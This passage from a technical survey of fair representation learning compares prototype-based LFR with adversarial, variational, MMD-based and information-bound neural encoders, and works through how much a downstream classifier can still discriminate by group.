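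Much of that gap involves marriage. In *Learning Representational Disparities*, Ravishankar, Shah and Neill (2025) found that 45% of men recorded as husbands had high incomes, compared with 9% of other men, which is close to the figure for women. The "husband" value is therefore both a strong clue to sex and one of the better predictors of income, so an encoder can't easily hide sex without losing some information about income.

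Zemel and colleagues compared LFR with ordinary logistic regression and two earlier fairness methods. One was logistic regression with a penalty for dependence on the protected attribute. The other was a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, trained after changing enough recorded outcomes to equalise the groups' positive rates. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average difference between score and true outcome, and discrimination as the gap between the two groups' average scores. LFR reached very low discrimination with fairly high accuracy on all three datasets, and neither earlier fairness method matched its overall performance.

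Zemel and colleagues found this surprising, since LFR does not penalise discrimination directly. The proof makes it less surprising, because it shows that their measure of discrimination is at most half the parity loss. For the same reason, the measure cannot detect groups that a cut-off would separate.

The accuracy is less impressive when compared with that of a trivial rule that predicts the more common outcome for everybody, which involves no discrimination. Ravishankar and colleagues rebuilt LFR and checked that their version matched the original results on the German and Adult data. The last column below shows the trivial rule's accuracy.

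| Dataset | LFR accuracy | LFR discrimination | Accuracy of one answer for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.594 | 0.015 | 0.70 |
| Adult | 0.655 | 0.012 | 0.75 |
| Heritage Health | 0.690 | 0.002 | about 0.85 |

The comparison is somewhat harsh, because this measure of accuracy penalises cautious scores. Giving everyone in the Adult data a score of 0.25, the true share of high earners, would give an accuracy of only 0.63. So LFR's scores may rank people better than you would expect from the table. Still, on Adult they are only slightly more accurate than that uninformative score.

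LFR also had the best results for individual fairness, which Zemel and colleagues measured by comparing each person's score with those of the most similar people in the data. This is weak evidence on its own, since a method that gave everyone the same score would get a perfect result.

#### Could a vendor still predict the group?

To check whether the representation hid the group, Zemel and colleagues trained a predictor of A on the assignments. On all three datasets, its accuracy was much closer to 0.5, their figure for random guessing, than that of a predictor trained on the original features. But the predictor was linear, so by the proof above, its average output is the same in both groups when the parity loss is zero, whatever its weights. It would also have failed to detect the group in the two-prototype example, even though a single cut-off there identifies everyone in group 0.

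They also looked for the prototype whose average assignment differed most between the groups, and in the Adult test data that difference was 0.0027. This is an excellent result for a vendor who receives one sampled prototype. With 10 prototypes, the total variation distance could be at most 10 × 0.0027 / 2 = 0.0135, so no rule could select the two groups at rates more than 1.35 percentage points apart. With 30 prototypes, the limit would be about 4 points.

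The figure offers almost no protection against a vendor who receives the assignments themselves. Suppose everyone in group 0 had an assignment of 0.501 to some prototype, and everyone in group 1 had 0.499. The difference would be only 0.002, yet a cut-off at 0.5 would separate the groups completely. Zemel and colleagues concluded that the protected attribute had been "essentially forgotten". This holds for the sampled prototype, but it does not follow for the assignments that their predictors used.

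#### Reusing the representation

A last experiment tested whether a second vendor could use the same representation for another purpose. Zemel and colleagues removed age from the Adult features and trained the encoder as before, to predict income while hiding sex. They then trained a linear predictor of age on the assignments. Its accuracy was less than 7% lower than that of a linear predictor trained on the original features, and discrimination between men and women was more than 97% lower. This was promising, because the encoder had not been trained to keep information about age. But the second vendor's model was again linear, so the result is what would be expected from the proof, and the experiment doesn't show what a more flexible model would have done.

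### What later comparisons found

Researchers soon found the leak in real data by using more flexible models. Louizos and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the protected attribute from LFR's assignments. On the Adult data, LFR had the highest accuracy and the lowest discrimination of the methods they compared, but the random forest could still detect a person's sex. In the experiments Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020) reported in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, a random forest recovered sex from LFR's output with 98% accuracy. When models were trained to predict income instead, the demographic parity gap was 0.07 with logistic regression and 0.16 with a random forest, so a vendor could more than double the gap just by choosing a different kind of model.

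Using separate feature weights for men and women may make the leak worse, because the prototype assignments can then contain information about sex that was not in the other features. An encoder that sees only those other features cannot add such information. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues suggest this explanation for the leak in two neural encoders that also take the protected attribute as an input.

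LFR is also difficult to train. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) report that it was sensitive to its settings and starting values and often got stuck. They ran it 100 times with different settings on each of five random splits of the data, and got good results only by choosing among many attempts. Their own neural encoder did better across most of the trade-offs between accuracy and discrimination that they examined, on both Adult and records of US diabetes patients.

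The method has nevertheless remained a common baseline, partly because it is easy to obtain. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) documents a version in AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit from IBM. Chen and colleagues included the toolkit's version of LFR in a comparison of 17 methods on eight prediction tasks. Across all the methods, fairness improved significantly in 46% of cases and predictive performance fell significantly in 53%. No method gave the best trade-off between the two in all cases.

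LFR's results vary with the dataset. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) measured the ratio between the groups' positive rates in the processed data, where 1 means parity. LFR raised it from 0.360 to 0.601 on Adult and from 0.897 to 1 on German credit, but barely changed it on the COMPAS reoffending data, from 0.788 to 0.786. Reweighing, a much simpler method that only gives some training examples more weight than others, brought the ratio to 1 on all three. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested classifiers trained on artificial records generated to protect privacy. They also found reweighing to be among the three most reliable methods in their benchmark, though it often reduced predictive performance. Since LFR is so sensitive to its settings, its results in such comparisons probably also depend on how each team tuned it.

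LFR also works poorly on images. It reconstructs each person as a weighted average of a few prototypes, and Edwards and Storkey doubted this could work for pictures. *The Prototype Fairness Illusion*, a self-published paper from 2026, tried it on photographs of celebrities. Pixel distances are a poor measure of how similar two faces are, so each person was assigned nearly equally to all the prototypes. The parity loss fell almost to zero, but accuracy on the prediction task was only 52%, close to guessing. Moving the prototypes into the internal features of a neural network raised accuracy to 92%, but a predictor could then identify the protected attribute about 93% of the time, however heavily the training weighted parity.

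Louizos and colleagues attribute both the leakage and the coarse descriptions to the method's basic design, which sorts people into clusters and matches only the clusters' average shares. Zemel and colleagues had already proposed replacing the prototypes with codes made of many separate numbers, which can describe far more kinds of people than a few clusters can.

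## Neural encoders: adversaries, variational models and distribution matching

Around 2015, researchers began replacing prototypes with neural encoders. A neural encoder turns a person's features into a row of numbers, often 8 to 50, each of which can take any value. As in LFR, the encoder is trained to hide the group, keep information about the person and predict the outcome. The main change is how training measures whether Z hides the group, because LFR's comparison of average assignments missed too much.

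### Training against an adversary

Edwards and Storkey measure this with an adversary, a network that learns to guess the group from Z while the encoder learns to defeat it. Their full model has four networks. The encoder produces Z from X, the decoder reconstructs X from Z, the predictor estimates Y from Z, and the adversary outputs h(Z), its probability that the person belongs to group 1. The joint loss is

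L = αC + βD + γE

where C is the squared reconstruction error, E is the prediction loss, and α, β and γ are weights. D is the adversary's score:

D = average of A log h(Z) + (1 − A) log(1 − h(Z))

With two groups of equal size, an adversary that answers 0.5 for everybody scores −0.69, and one that is always certain and right scores 0. Training adjusts the adversary's parameters, φ, to make D as high as possible, and the parameters of the other three networks, θ, to make L as low as possible against that adversary:

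min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>φ</sub> L(θ, φ)

Ideally, one would train the adversary to its best after every small change to the encoder, but this would take far too long. Edwards and Storkey instead alternate single steps for the two sides, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake images and another learns to spot them. A full round looks like this:

```
θ = encoder, decoder and predictor;  φ = adversary

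Adversary's turn
  draw a batch of people (X, Y, A)
  Z ← encoder(X)
  D ← average of A·log h(Z) + (1 − A)·log(1 − h(Z))
  φ ← φ + step size × slope of βD in φ

Encoder's turn
  draw a new batch of people (X, Y, A)
  Z ← encoder(X)
  C ← average of ‖X − decoder(Z)‖²
  E ← average of −Y·log predictor(Z) − (1 − Y)·log(1 − predictor(Z))
  D ← the same formula as before, with the updated adversary
  L ← αC + βD + γE
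  θ ← θ − step size × slope of L in θ
```

(The published pseudocode mixes up θ and φ in its update lines. This version follows the paper's equations.)

After training, the data owner needs only the encoder. The encoder takes only X as input, so the owner doesn't have to know a new applicant's group. Training requires everyone's A, but Y appears only in the term E, so people without a recorded outcome can still contribute to the other two terms.

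The encoder and the adversary have to improve at about the same pace. If the adversary is nearly always right, the encoder gets almost no training signal. For a member of group 1, the slope of D with respect to the adversary's raw output is 1 − h(Z), which falls from 0.5 when the adversary gives both groups equal probability to 0.01 when it gives group 1 a probability of 99%. If the adversary is poor, the slope is larger but does not point towards the information that needs removing. Edwards and Storkey tried freezing the adversary when its accuracy rose above 90% and the encoder when it fell below 60%, which sometimes helped.

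The objective is also flawed because the encoder can lower D further by misleading the current adversary than by hiding the group. Suppose Z is 1 for everyone in group 1 and −1 for everyone in group 0, and the adversary gives group 1 a probability of 0.9 when Z is 1 and 0.1 when Z is −1. D is then log 0.9, about −0.11. If the encoder swaps the two values, D drops to log 0.1, about −2.3, which is lower than the −0.69 it would reach by hiding the group completely. But Z still reveals everyone's group. The adversary then learns the new code, the encoder can swap again, and the two may keep repeating this cycle.

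Edwards and Storkey offer no proof that the alternation converges and acknowledge that it is unstable. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) steadied the interaction and reported better hiding and better reconstruction than earlier methods, but it also warned that an encoder trained against a weak adversary may still leak to a strong one. The instability remains a concern. *FairITR* (2026), which develops rules for assigning people to treatments, adds a second penalty as a safeguard against it, based on the covariance between each output u and the protected attribute. For two groups,

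Cov(u, A) = P(A = 1) P(A = 0) [E(u | A = 1) − E(u | A = 0)]

This needs no adversary, but it compares only averages, so it has the same blind spot as LFR's parity loss.

### Fitting the adversary's loss to the fairness goal

Edwards and Storkey's adversary measures dependence in general. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, give it an objective that corresponds directly to a fairness definition. Their method is known as LAFTR. For demographic parity, the adversary maximises the difference between its average outputs in the two groups:

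L<sub>DP</sub>(h) = E[h(Z) | A = 1] − E[h(Z) | A = 0]

The highest possible value is the total variation distance between the groups. It also limits what any vendor can do:

1. Take any downstream classifier and suppose that its approval rates in the two groups differ by Δ.
2. An adversary could copy that classifier's decisions, or reverse them if they favour group 0, and would then score exactly Δ.
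3. The best adversary scores at least as much, so no downstream classifier can have a larger gap than the best adversary's score.

But this limit comes from the best possible adversary, and training produces one of unknown quality. A low score during training therefore proves little.

For equalized odds, the adversary also receives Y, and its objective adds up the differences among people with the same outcome:

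L<sub>EO</sub>(h) = Σ<sub>y</sub> { E[h(Z, y) | A = 1, Y = y] − E[h(Z, y) | A = 0, Y = y] }

where y takes the values 0 and 1. A weaker standard, equal opportunity, compares the groups for only one outcome, such as the people who would repay, and its objective keeps only that term. Both versions need Y for everyone in the training data.

The choice matters when base rates differ. In the loan example, 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 would repay. Suppose Z reveals exactly who would repay and nothing else. The demographic parity adversary can score 0.2 by guessing group 1 for everyone who would not repay, so training pushes the encoder to make Z less informative about repayment. The equalized odds adversary scores 0, so it does not push the encoder to change Z. On the Adult data, Madras and colleagues found that the encoder trained for a given standard usually gave the best accuracy at low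 levels of unfairness by that standard. The pattern was less consistent elsewhere, which they attribute to unstable training.

Madras and colleagues take separate averages for each group because Edwards and Storkey's loss averages over everyone, which can mislead the adversary when one group is small. They give an example that amounts to the following for 1,000 people:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
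| Z = 0 | 920 | 30 |
| Z = 1 | 30 | 20 |

Most people with Z = 1 belong to group 0, so an adversary trained to maximise accuracy predicts group 0 for everyone and detects no difference. But a bank that approves people with Z = 1 accepts 40% of group 1 and about 3% of group 0. With separate averages for each group, the adversary scores 0.37, the full size of the gap. The example somewhat overstates the problem, since the encoder trains against the adversary's probabilities, not its final guesses. Here the adversary's probability that a person belongs to group 1 would be 3% for Z = 0 and 40% for Z = 1, so the original loss does register a small difference. Madras and colleagues also note that their objective, which uses separate averages, can be hard to optimise with gradients.

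### Ten medical predictions from one encoder

Madras and colleagues then tested whether one encoder could serve vendors with different purposes. Zemel and colleagues had tried this only with a linear predictor of age. Madras and colleagues used insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients from the Heritage Health data, with being over 70 as the protected attribute. The original outcome was whether a patient's Charlson index, an estimate of the risk of death over the next several years, was zero or above zero.

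They trained the encoder to reconstruct the records, so that Z would keep information for later uses, and to defeat an equalized odds adversary. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary networks on Z, with no fairness constraint, to predict ten new outcomes. Each outcome was whether the patient had made a claim for a particular group of conditions that year.

The table averages the gaps the paper reports for the ten outcomes. Each gap is the difference between the groups' false positive rates plus the difference between their false negative rates, so its maximum is 2.

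| Data given to the later networks | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Original features | 0.26 |
| Representation from an ordinary network | 0.24 |
| Representation from a network with a fairness penalty on its predictions | 0.23 |
| Representation trained against an adversary that saw only predictions and true outcomes | 0.25 |
| LAFTR | 0.16 |

LAFTR was the fairest on seven of the ten outcomes. It reduced the gap for acute respiratory conditions from 0.181 with the original features to 0.051, but it made almost no difference for trauma (0.020 and 0.019). Madras and colleagues report an average reduction of about 20%, though the ten pairs of figures imply about 40%. LAFTR lost only slightly more accuracy than the other representations.

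The third and fourth rows are probably the most useful part of the result. Making one model's predictions fair did almost nothing to make later models fairer, so the penalty has to apply to Z itself. LAFTR still did not hide age completely. A newly trained network could predict the age group from Z with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group and 78.7% for predicting from the ordinary network's representation.

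### Variational encoders

An adversary has to find information about the group before training can remove it. Louizos and colleagues try to avoid putting it into Z in the first place. Their variational fair autoencoder gives A directly to the decoder, so that Z need not carry it. In the basic version, a training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder takes a person's X and A, and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in Z.
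2. The program draws Z at random from the bell curves that these describe.
3. The decoder takes Z and A and reconstructs X.
4. Training adjusts both networks to raise this lower bound on how probable the model makes the person's features:

log p(X | A) ≥ E[log p(X | Z, A)] − KL(q(Z | X, A) ‖ p(Z))

The first term on the right rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution for this person, and p(Z) is a standard bell curve, the same for everyone. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p(Z). The more Z reveals about people, the larger this divergence is on average.

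Encoding information about the group in Z therefore increases the divergence without improving the reconstruction, because the decoder already has A. With groups of equal size, including a copy of A in Z would raise the average divergence by at least 0.69 nats (1 bit). *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) points out that ideal networks with optimal training would make Z independent of A without any further penalty.

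Real networks only approximate this. Louizos and colleagues also explain that if A and Y are correlated, an encoder trained without Y may discard information needed to predict it. Their full model therefore also trains Z to predict Y, but anything that predicts Y then gives some information about A, whatever the decoder receives. To reduce this leakage, they added a penalty on the distance between the two groups' distributions of Z, measured by maximum mean discrepancy. They also gave later models a random draw of Z instead of its mean, because the noise helped to hide the group.

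In their 2015 experiments, the penalty considerably reduced discrimination on the Adult dataset. On the Heritage Health data, both a linear model and a random forest could detect the protected attribute without the penalty, but only the random forest could with it. The Heritage Health accuracy figures are not very informative, because only 15% of patients went to hospital and every classifier predicted that nobody would.

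Another test used photographs of 38 people and treated the direction of the light as the attribute to remove. A linear model's accuracy in identifying which of five directions the light came from fell from 96% to 57%, while accuracy in identifying the person rose from 78% to 85%. Removing information that is irrelevant to the outcome can improve predictions. Race, sex and age are harder cases because they usually correlate with the recorded outcomes.

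### Comparing distributions directly

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can also serve as the only penalty on an encoder. Each training step takes a batch of Z from each group and measures how similar people are within and between the groups:

MMD² = E[k(Z₀, Z₀′)] + E[k(Z₁, Z₁′)] − 2E[k(Z₀, Z₁)]

Here Z₀ and Z₀′ are the representations of two random members of group 0, Z₁ and Z₁′ are those of two random members of group 1, and k is a similarity measure called a kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(z, z′) = exp(−g‖z − z′‖²), where g controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, so it would detect the leak in LFR, where the averages matched but the spreads differed. MMD is computed directly from the formula, so there is no adversary to train.

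A small MMD is much weaker evidence than a zero MMD that the groups are indistinguishable. Suppose everyone in group 0 is at −0.01 and everyone in group 1 is at 0.01, with g = 1. MMD² is then 2 − 2exp(−0.0004), or about 0.0008, yet a cut-off at zero separates the groups perfectly. An encoder can therefore lower the penalty just by shrinking Z. MMD was also misleading in the experiment by Madras and colleagues. The ordinary network's representation had an MMD of 0.011, while the representation from a version of the encoder whose adversary saw only predictions and true outcomes had an MMD of 0.000034, about 300 times smaller. A new network could still predict age from either representation with the same accuracy, 78.7%.

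MMD belongs to a wider family called integral probability metrics:

IPM(P, Q) = max over v in V of |E<sub>P</sub>[v(Z)] − E<sub>Q</sub>[v(Z)]|

P and Q are the two groups' distributions, and V is a set of test functions. The metric is the largest difference between the groups' averages for any function in V. If V contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the metric is the total variation distance. If V contains only functions with a slope of at most 1, it is the Wasserstein distance. LAFTR's adversary also fits the formula, with V as the set of functions that its network can represent, so adversarial training and distribution matching overlap. Some choices of V require a search for the function with the largest difference at each step, which amounts to training an adversary, while MMD can be computed directly from a formula.

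In every case the metric misses differences that only functions outside V can detect. In *KINDER*, Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to treating information as removed once a chosen adversary or test model fails to find it. Their alternative expands Z into many random cosine features, computes each group's average and removes the directions in which the averages differ. It needs no adversary and, after training, can be applied to new people without knowing their group. Their guarantee for every possible function also assumes a particular model of how groups differ. Without that assumption, the method removes only the kinds of difference it has measured.

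### Bounds on mutual information

Mutual information between A and Z would detect any dependence, but it is usually impossible to compute for a neural encoder. Training has to use a bound instead. Edwards and Storkey's adversary provides a lower one, since for any adversary

D + H(A) ≤ I(A; Z)

with equality only for the best possible adversary. Lowering the left side does not necessarily lower the right. The encoder may just have moved the information to where this adversary can't find it, as in the example with the swapped values.

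*Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) uses an upper bound, which is safer in principle because pushing it down limits the true quantity. With a variational encoder that takes only X, one such bound is

I(A; Z) ≤ E[KL(q(Z | X) ‖ p(Z))] − E[log p(X | Z, A)] − H(X | A)

The first term on the right measures how much Z reveals about people in general, and the second is the reconstruction error when the decoder is given A. These are the terms of a variational autoencoder with the signs reversed. H(X | A) depends only on the data, so it doesn't affect training. The method optimizes a single objective instead of two opposing ones and needs no group labels after training. The paper reports results that match or exceed those of the adversarial methods of the time.

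This bound can be very loose. With two groups, Z can carry at most 1 bit of information about A, but a detailed record may have many bits of reconstruction error, so the right side can stay far above 1 bit however well Z hides the group. Nobody can calculate H(X | A) exactly for real records either, so although the bound is useful for training, it is a poor certificate. An encoder can also lower the bound by discarding information unrelated to the group.

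Some methods estimate information in the predictions instead. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) penalises an estimate of the information that a model's predicted probabilities give about A among people with the same outcome. Predictions for a few classes are much easier to handle than a long representation vector. But the penalty constrains only one model's output, and the experiment by Madras and colleagues suggests that this gives later models little protection.

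### Protected attributes that are numbers

These methods were designed mainly for attributes with a few categories. Age and income have many values, and a dataset may contain only one person with each exact value, which leaves no groups whose distributions can be compared. Researchers usually divide the range into bins, but this can hide large differences within a bin. Suppose applicants are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 59, and a bank approves everyone in their twenties and forties but nobody in their thirties or fifties. The approval rate is 50% both under 40 and from 40 up, so an encoder trained on those two bins has no difference in approval rates to correct.

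Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, compare the distribution of Z at each value of the attribute with its distribution in the whole population, and average the results:

EIPM = E<sub>A</sub>[IPM(P(Z | A), P(Z))]

To estimate the distribution at one person's age, the method weights everyone else by how close they are in age. For a 43-year-old, people aged 42 and 44 get large weights and a 70-year-old gets almost none. The method uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as the metric, which has a direct formula, so there is no need to train an adversary for every person in the data.

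They measure unfairness as the average distance between the mean score at each age and the overall mean score. In the example with the four decades it is 0.5. For any downstream model f,

unfairness of f ≤ EIPM + 2κ

where κ is the largest distance between f and the best-matching test function. The second term limits the guarantee severely. MMD's test functions are smooth, whereas an approval cut-off jumps from 0 to 1. No smooth function can stay closer to that jump than 0.5, so 2κ is at least 1 and the bound allows any gap at all. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to smooth prediction models. The method also handles only one numerical attribute at a time.

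Their experiments give good reason to avoid bins. In simulations with 100 people, estimates based on two, three or four bins were less accurate than the weighted estimate, and their bias grew with the number of bins. With age as the protected attribute in Adult, encoders trained on two bins stopped getting fairer beyond a certain level. Adding more bins to MMD stopped helping at about ten bins on Adult and three on a dataset of US crime rates, where the attribute was the Black share of a community's population. The new method gave better trade-offs than all of these encoders, and better than an adversary adapted to predict a number.

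*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) handles several protected attributes at once, categorical or numeric. Its penalty is distance covariance, which compares how far apart pairs of people are in Z with how far apart they are in A. It is zero only when Z and A are independent. As with LAFTR, the owner can apply the penalty to everyone together or separately to the people with each outcome.

### How the families compare

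All these encoders need A during training. Whether they also need it afterwards depends more on the individual design than on the family. Louizos and colleagues' encoder takes A as an input, as did LAFTR's in its experiments, but Edwards and Storkey's does not.

| Penalty | Training | Need for Y | Protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | two opposing objectives, often unstable | for equalized odds or equal opportunity | classifiers no better than the adversary at finding the group |
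| Variational model alone | one objective | optional, but helps to keep Z useful | any classifier in the ideal case, but leaks when Y correlates with A |
| MMD | one objective, needs a suitable kernel | only to match groups within each outcome | mainly smooth classifiers |
| Upper bound on mutual information | one objective | none | any classifier if the bound is tight, which it seldom is |

Most of the evidence that neural encoders beat prototypes comes from 2015 to 2018, when researchers compared their methods mostly with LFR and a few others. More recent comparisons have been less favorable. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested LAFTR and other fairness methods on seven image datasets, and tuned an ordinary network just as carefully. Most of the fairness methods did not significantly outperform the ordinary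 network when accuracy was also counted. Altering the training images in several ways at once, a standard technique not specific to fairness, worked more reliably. The benchmark is a demanding test for an encoder like LAFTR because it measured whether accuracy gaps shrank without a loss for any group, not whether Z hides the protected attribute.

Another recent approach avoids training an encoder for each dataset. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) takes representations from a network pretrained for use on many different tables. These representations gave competitive trade-offs with three kinds of downstream classifier. The paper compared them with LFR and with removing linear correlation. The latter worked best when the downstream classifier was also linear. These comparisons don't show how the representations would perform against adversarial or variational encoders.

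Luo and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the neural families. They set limits on the demographic parity gap, between 0.04 and 0.16 on Adult, and trained each method 20 times on different random samples. LAFTR, two other encoders that rely on labels and one that limits mutual information could meet the limits on validation data but often exceeded them on data from new people, even for the outcome used in training. A variational encoder with an upper bound on information did better on Adult and Heritage Health. When the later task was to predict the protected attribute, all five exceeded the limits more often. Only the two methods with statistical certificates, one of them Luo and colleagues' own, stayed within the limits.

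Some encoders also did worse when their representations were reused for a new task. Luo and colleagues trained encoders on the Heritage Health data with sex as the protected attribute and age withheld, then used the representations to predict age. LAFTR and both information-based encoders exceeded the limits more often than on the original task. Most encoders that had relied on labels for the original outcome, including LAFTR, also gave the least accurate predictions of age. Madras and colleagues had reported better transfer in 2018, but they trained the encoder with a reconstruction objective in place of the original prediction task, which may explain part of the difference.

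## How much a later classifier can still discriminate

Neural encoders usually leave some information about the group in Z. How much harm this leakage allows depends on how well the best possible model could guess a person's group from Z. That model's performance limits the gap between the groups' approval rates for every classifier a vendor might train on Z, but hardly anyone can measure it.

### From guessing the group to a gap in approvals

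An auditor is a fresh model that someone trains on Z to guess the group once the encoder is final, whereas an adversary trains alongside the encoder. A suitable score for either is balanced accuracy, here the average of the model's accuracy in the two groups:

BA = ½ [P(guess 0 | A = 0) + P(guess 1 | A = 1)]

In group 0, the chance of guessing 0 is one minus the chance of guessing 1, so

BA = ½ + ½ [P(guess 1 | A = 1) − P(guess 1 | A = 0)]

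The bracket has the same form as the score of LAFTR's adversary. Its highest possible value is therefore the total variation distance, which also limits the gap of every downstream classifier. The best possible auditor scores BA* = ½ + ½ TV, and so

demographic parity gap ≤ TV = 2BA* − 1

The best auditor guesses group 1 whenever a value of Z is more common in group 1 than in group 0. In the earlier example where Z was low, middle or high, it guesses group 1 only for "low". It correctly identifies 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, a balanced accuracy of 60%. That is only 10 points better than chance, but a bank that turns away everyone marked "low" would still produce a 20-point gap between the groups' rejection rates. If the best auditor's balanced accuracy were 55%, a 10-point gap would still be possible.

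When one group is small, ordinary accuracy can hide how well an auditor distinguishes the groups. In the 1,000-person example from Madras and colleagues, an auditor that guesses group 1 when Z = 1 has a balanced accuracy of 68%, which matches the 37-point gap in that example. But its ordinary accuracy is slightly lower than that of an auditor that always guesses group 0.

A small limit on the difference between approval rates also does little to limit their ratio, as *Provably Fair Representations* points out. Suppose one value of Z occurs for 1% of group 1 and 0.1% of group 0, and Z otherwise reveals nothing. The best auditor scores barely above 50%, and no classifier's approval rates can differ by more than 0.9 percentage points. But a bank that approves only the people with that value accepts group 0 at a tenth of the rate for group 1, far below the 80 percent rule. The lowest possible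 ratio depends on the most revealing value of Z. For groups of equal size, it is (1 − η)/η, where η is the probability that a person with that value belongs to the group it makes more likely. Every classifier therefore satisfies the 80 percent rule only if no value of Z makes either group more than about 56% likely.

### What a small amount of mutual information allows

Many encoders are designed to keep the mutual information between Z and the protected attribute low, which also limits the gap. If the two groups are equal in size, the distribution of Z in the whole population is M = (P₀ + P₁)/2, where P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of Z in each group.

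1. The mutual information is the average divergence of the groups from the population: I(A; Z) = ½ KL(P₀ ‖ M) + ½ KL(P₁ ‖ M).
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard theorem, states that KL(P ‖ M) ≥ 2 TV(P, M)² when we measure the divergence in nats.
3. M lies halfway between the groups, so each group is at a distance of TV/2 from it. Each divergence is therefore at least 2(TV/2)² = TV²/2, and so is their average.

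Hence

gap ≤ TV ≤ √(2I)

An encoder with I = 0.005 nats has removed more than 99% of the 0.69 nats that would identify everybody's group, but it still allows a gap of up to √0.01, or 10 points. This limit is nearly tight. If Z is a single yes-or-no answer that is "yes" for 45% of group 0 and 55% of group 1, it contains 0.00501 nats and permits a gap of exactly 10 points. Because the limit is proportional to the square root of I, reducing it to 1 point would require a hundred times less information.

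The limit is higher when the groups differ in size. If a share p of people belong to group 1, the same steps give a limit of √(I / (2p(1 − p))). With p = 0.05 and I = 0.005 nats, the limit is about 23 points, because a small group contributes little to I even when Z reveals a good deal about its members.

In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021), Gupta, Ferber and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for any downstream classifier. Researchers had often justified penalties on mutual information with the data processing inequality, but that theorem limits only the information in the decisions, not the approval rates. The published limit is about twice as loose as √(2I) for groups of equal size, because the proof measures the distance between the groups without the factor of ½. In practice, knowing I is the harder problem. Gupta and colleagues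 trained their encoder on an estimated bound, and the encoder was one of those that often exceeded Luo and colleagues' limits on new people.

*Provably Fair Representations* offers another limit, based on the uncertainty about A that remains once Z is known:

gap ≤ 1 − h / max(P(A = 0), P(A = 1))

Here h is the probability, at most ½, of a yes-or-no event that is as uncertain as A is once Z is known. For groups of equal size and 0.005 nats, the formula also limits the gap to 10 points. It can be nearly useless when the groups differ in size. About 67% of the people in the Adult training data are men, so the formula would allow a gap of 51 points even if Z were independent of sex.

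### What an auditor can miss

These limits refer to the best possible auditor. A trained auditor can do no better, so its score is a lower bound on the leakage. If it scores 60%, a vendor can produce a gap of 20 points by using the auditor's guesses as the approval rule. A score of 50% doesn't rule out leakage, because a better auditor may still exist.

The auditor's model may be of the wrong kind, like the linear predictors that missed the leak in LFR. The auditor may also have too little data to learn a complicated pattern, and too few test cases for a precise score. With 1,000 test cases from each group, the usual 95% margin on a balanced accuracy near 50% is about 2.2 points either way, or 4.4 points on the gap. So even a score of exactly 50% would not rule out a gap of 4 points for that auditor's model.

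An adversary's score during training is even weaker evidence, because the encoder is trained to defeat that particular network. *Provably Fair Representations* notes that a vendor who cares only about accuracy may have an incentive to test the data with a weak model, so that the representation looks fair. Chouldechova and Roth see stronger downstream models as a problem for regulators as well as for the people who build encoders, since somebody has to certify that the data are fair to use.

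### Hidden attributes in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how misleading an adversary's score can be. They deleted emojis and user mentions from tweets and set two simple tasks: predicting whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and predicting whether it had mentioned another user. The attributes to hide were the tweet author's race, gender and age group. Each training set held about 160,000 tweets, with equal numbers for every combination of task label and attribute, so guessing gave 50% accuracy and ordinary accuracy equalled balanced accuracy.

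The encoder was a recurrent network, which reads a tweet word by word and outputs a row of numbers. Elazar and Goldberg trained it against a one-hidden-layer adversary, whose accuracy ended within about 4 points of chance in every setting. They then froze the encoder and trained a new network with the adversary's architecture on the same tweets.

| Task | Attribute | Auditor's accuracy, encoder trained without an adversary | Auditor's accuracy, encoder trained with an adversary | Gap this makes possible |
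|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 12 points |
| Mentions | race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 26 points |
| Mentions | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 17 points |
| Mentions | age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 15 points |

The last column applies 2BA − 1 to the auditor's accuracy after adversarial training. A determined vendor could achieve gaps at least this large, and possibly larger, since a stronger auditor might have found more.

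In the sentiment and race setting, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% when the fresh auditor's was 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used to train the encoder, the auditor reached 59.7%. Auditors also recovered the attributes from the encoder's training tweets, with accuracies between 58% and 64%, so the leakage was not just a failure to generalise. The auditor probably did better than the adversary because it was trained on a fixed encoder, whereas the adversary was trained on one that kept changing. Rare words also seem to have helped the auditors, since the tweets that nearly every auditor classified correctly contained rarer words, which the encoder had seen too seldom to learn to disguise.

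Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by giving it up to 8,000 hidden units, weighting it more heavily or using several adversaries together. Five adversaries lowered the auditor's accuracy on race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, which still allows a gap of almost 10 points. With ten, the encoder could no longer learn the main task. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed an attribute completely. When they made the data more realistic by linking race to sentiment in an 80:20 ratio, larger adversaries increased the leakage.

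The race labels are a weakness of the study. A model assigned them using the author's location and the words of the tweet, so they were unusually easy to predict from language. This can't explain the results for gender and age, because human annotators determined those labels from people's profiles.

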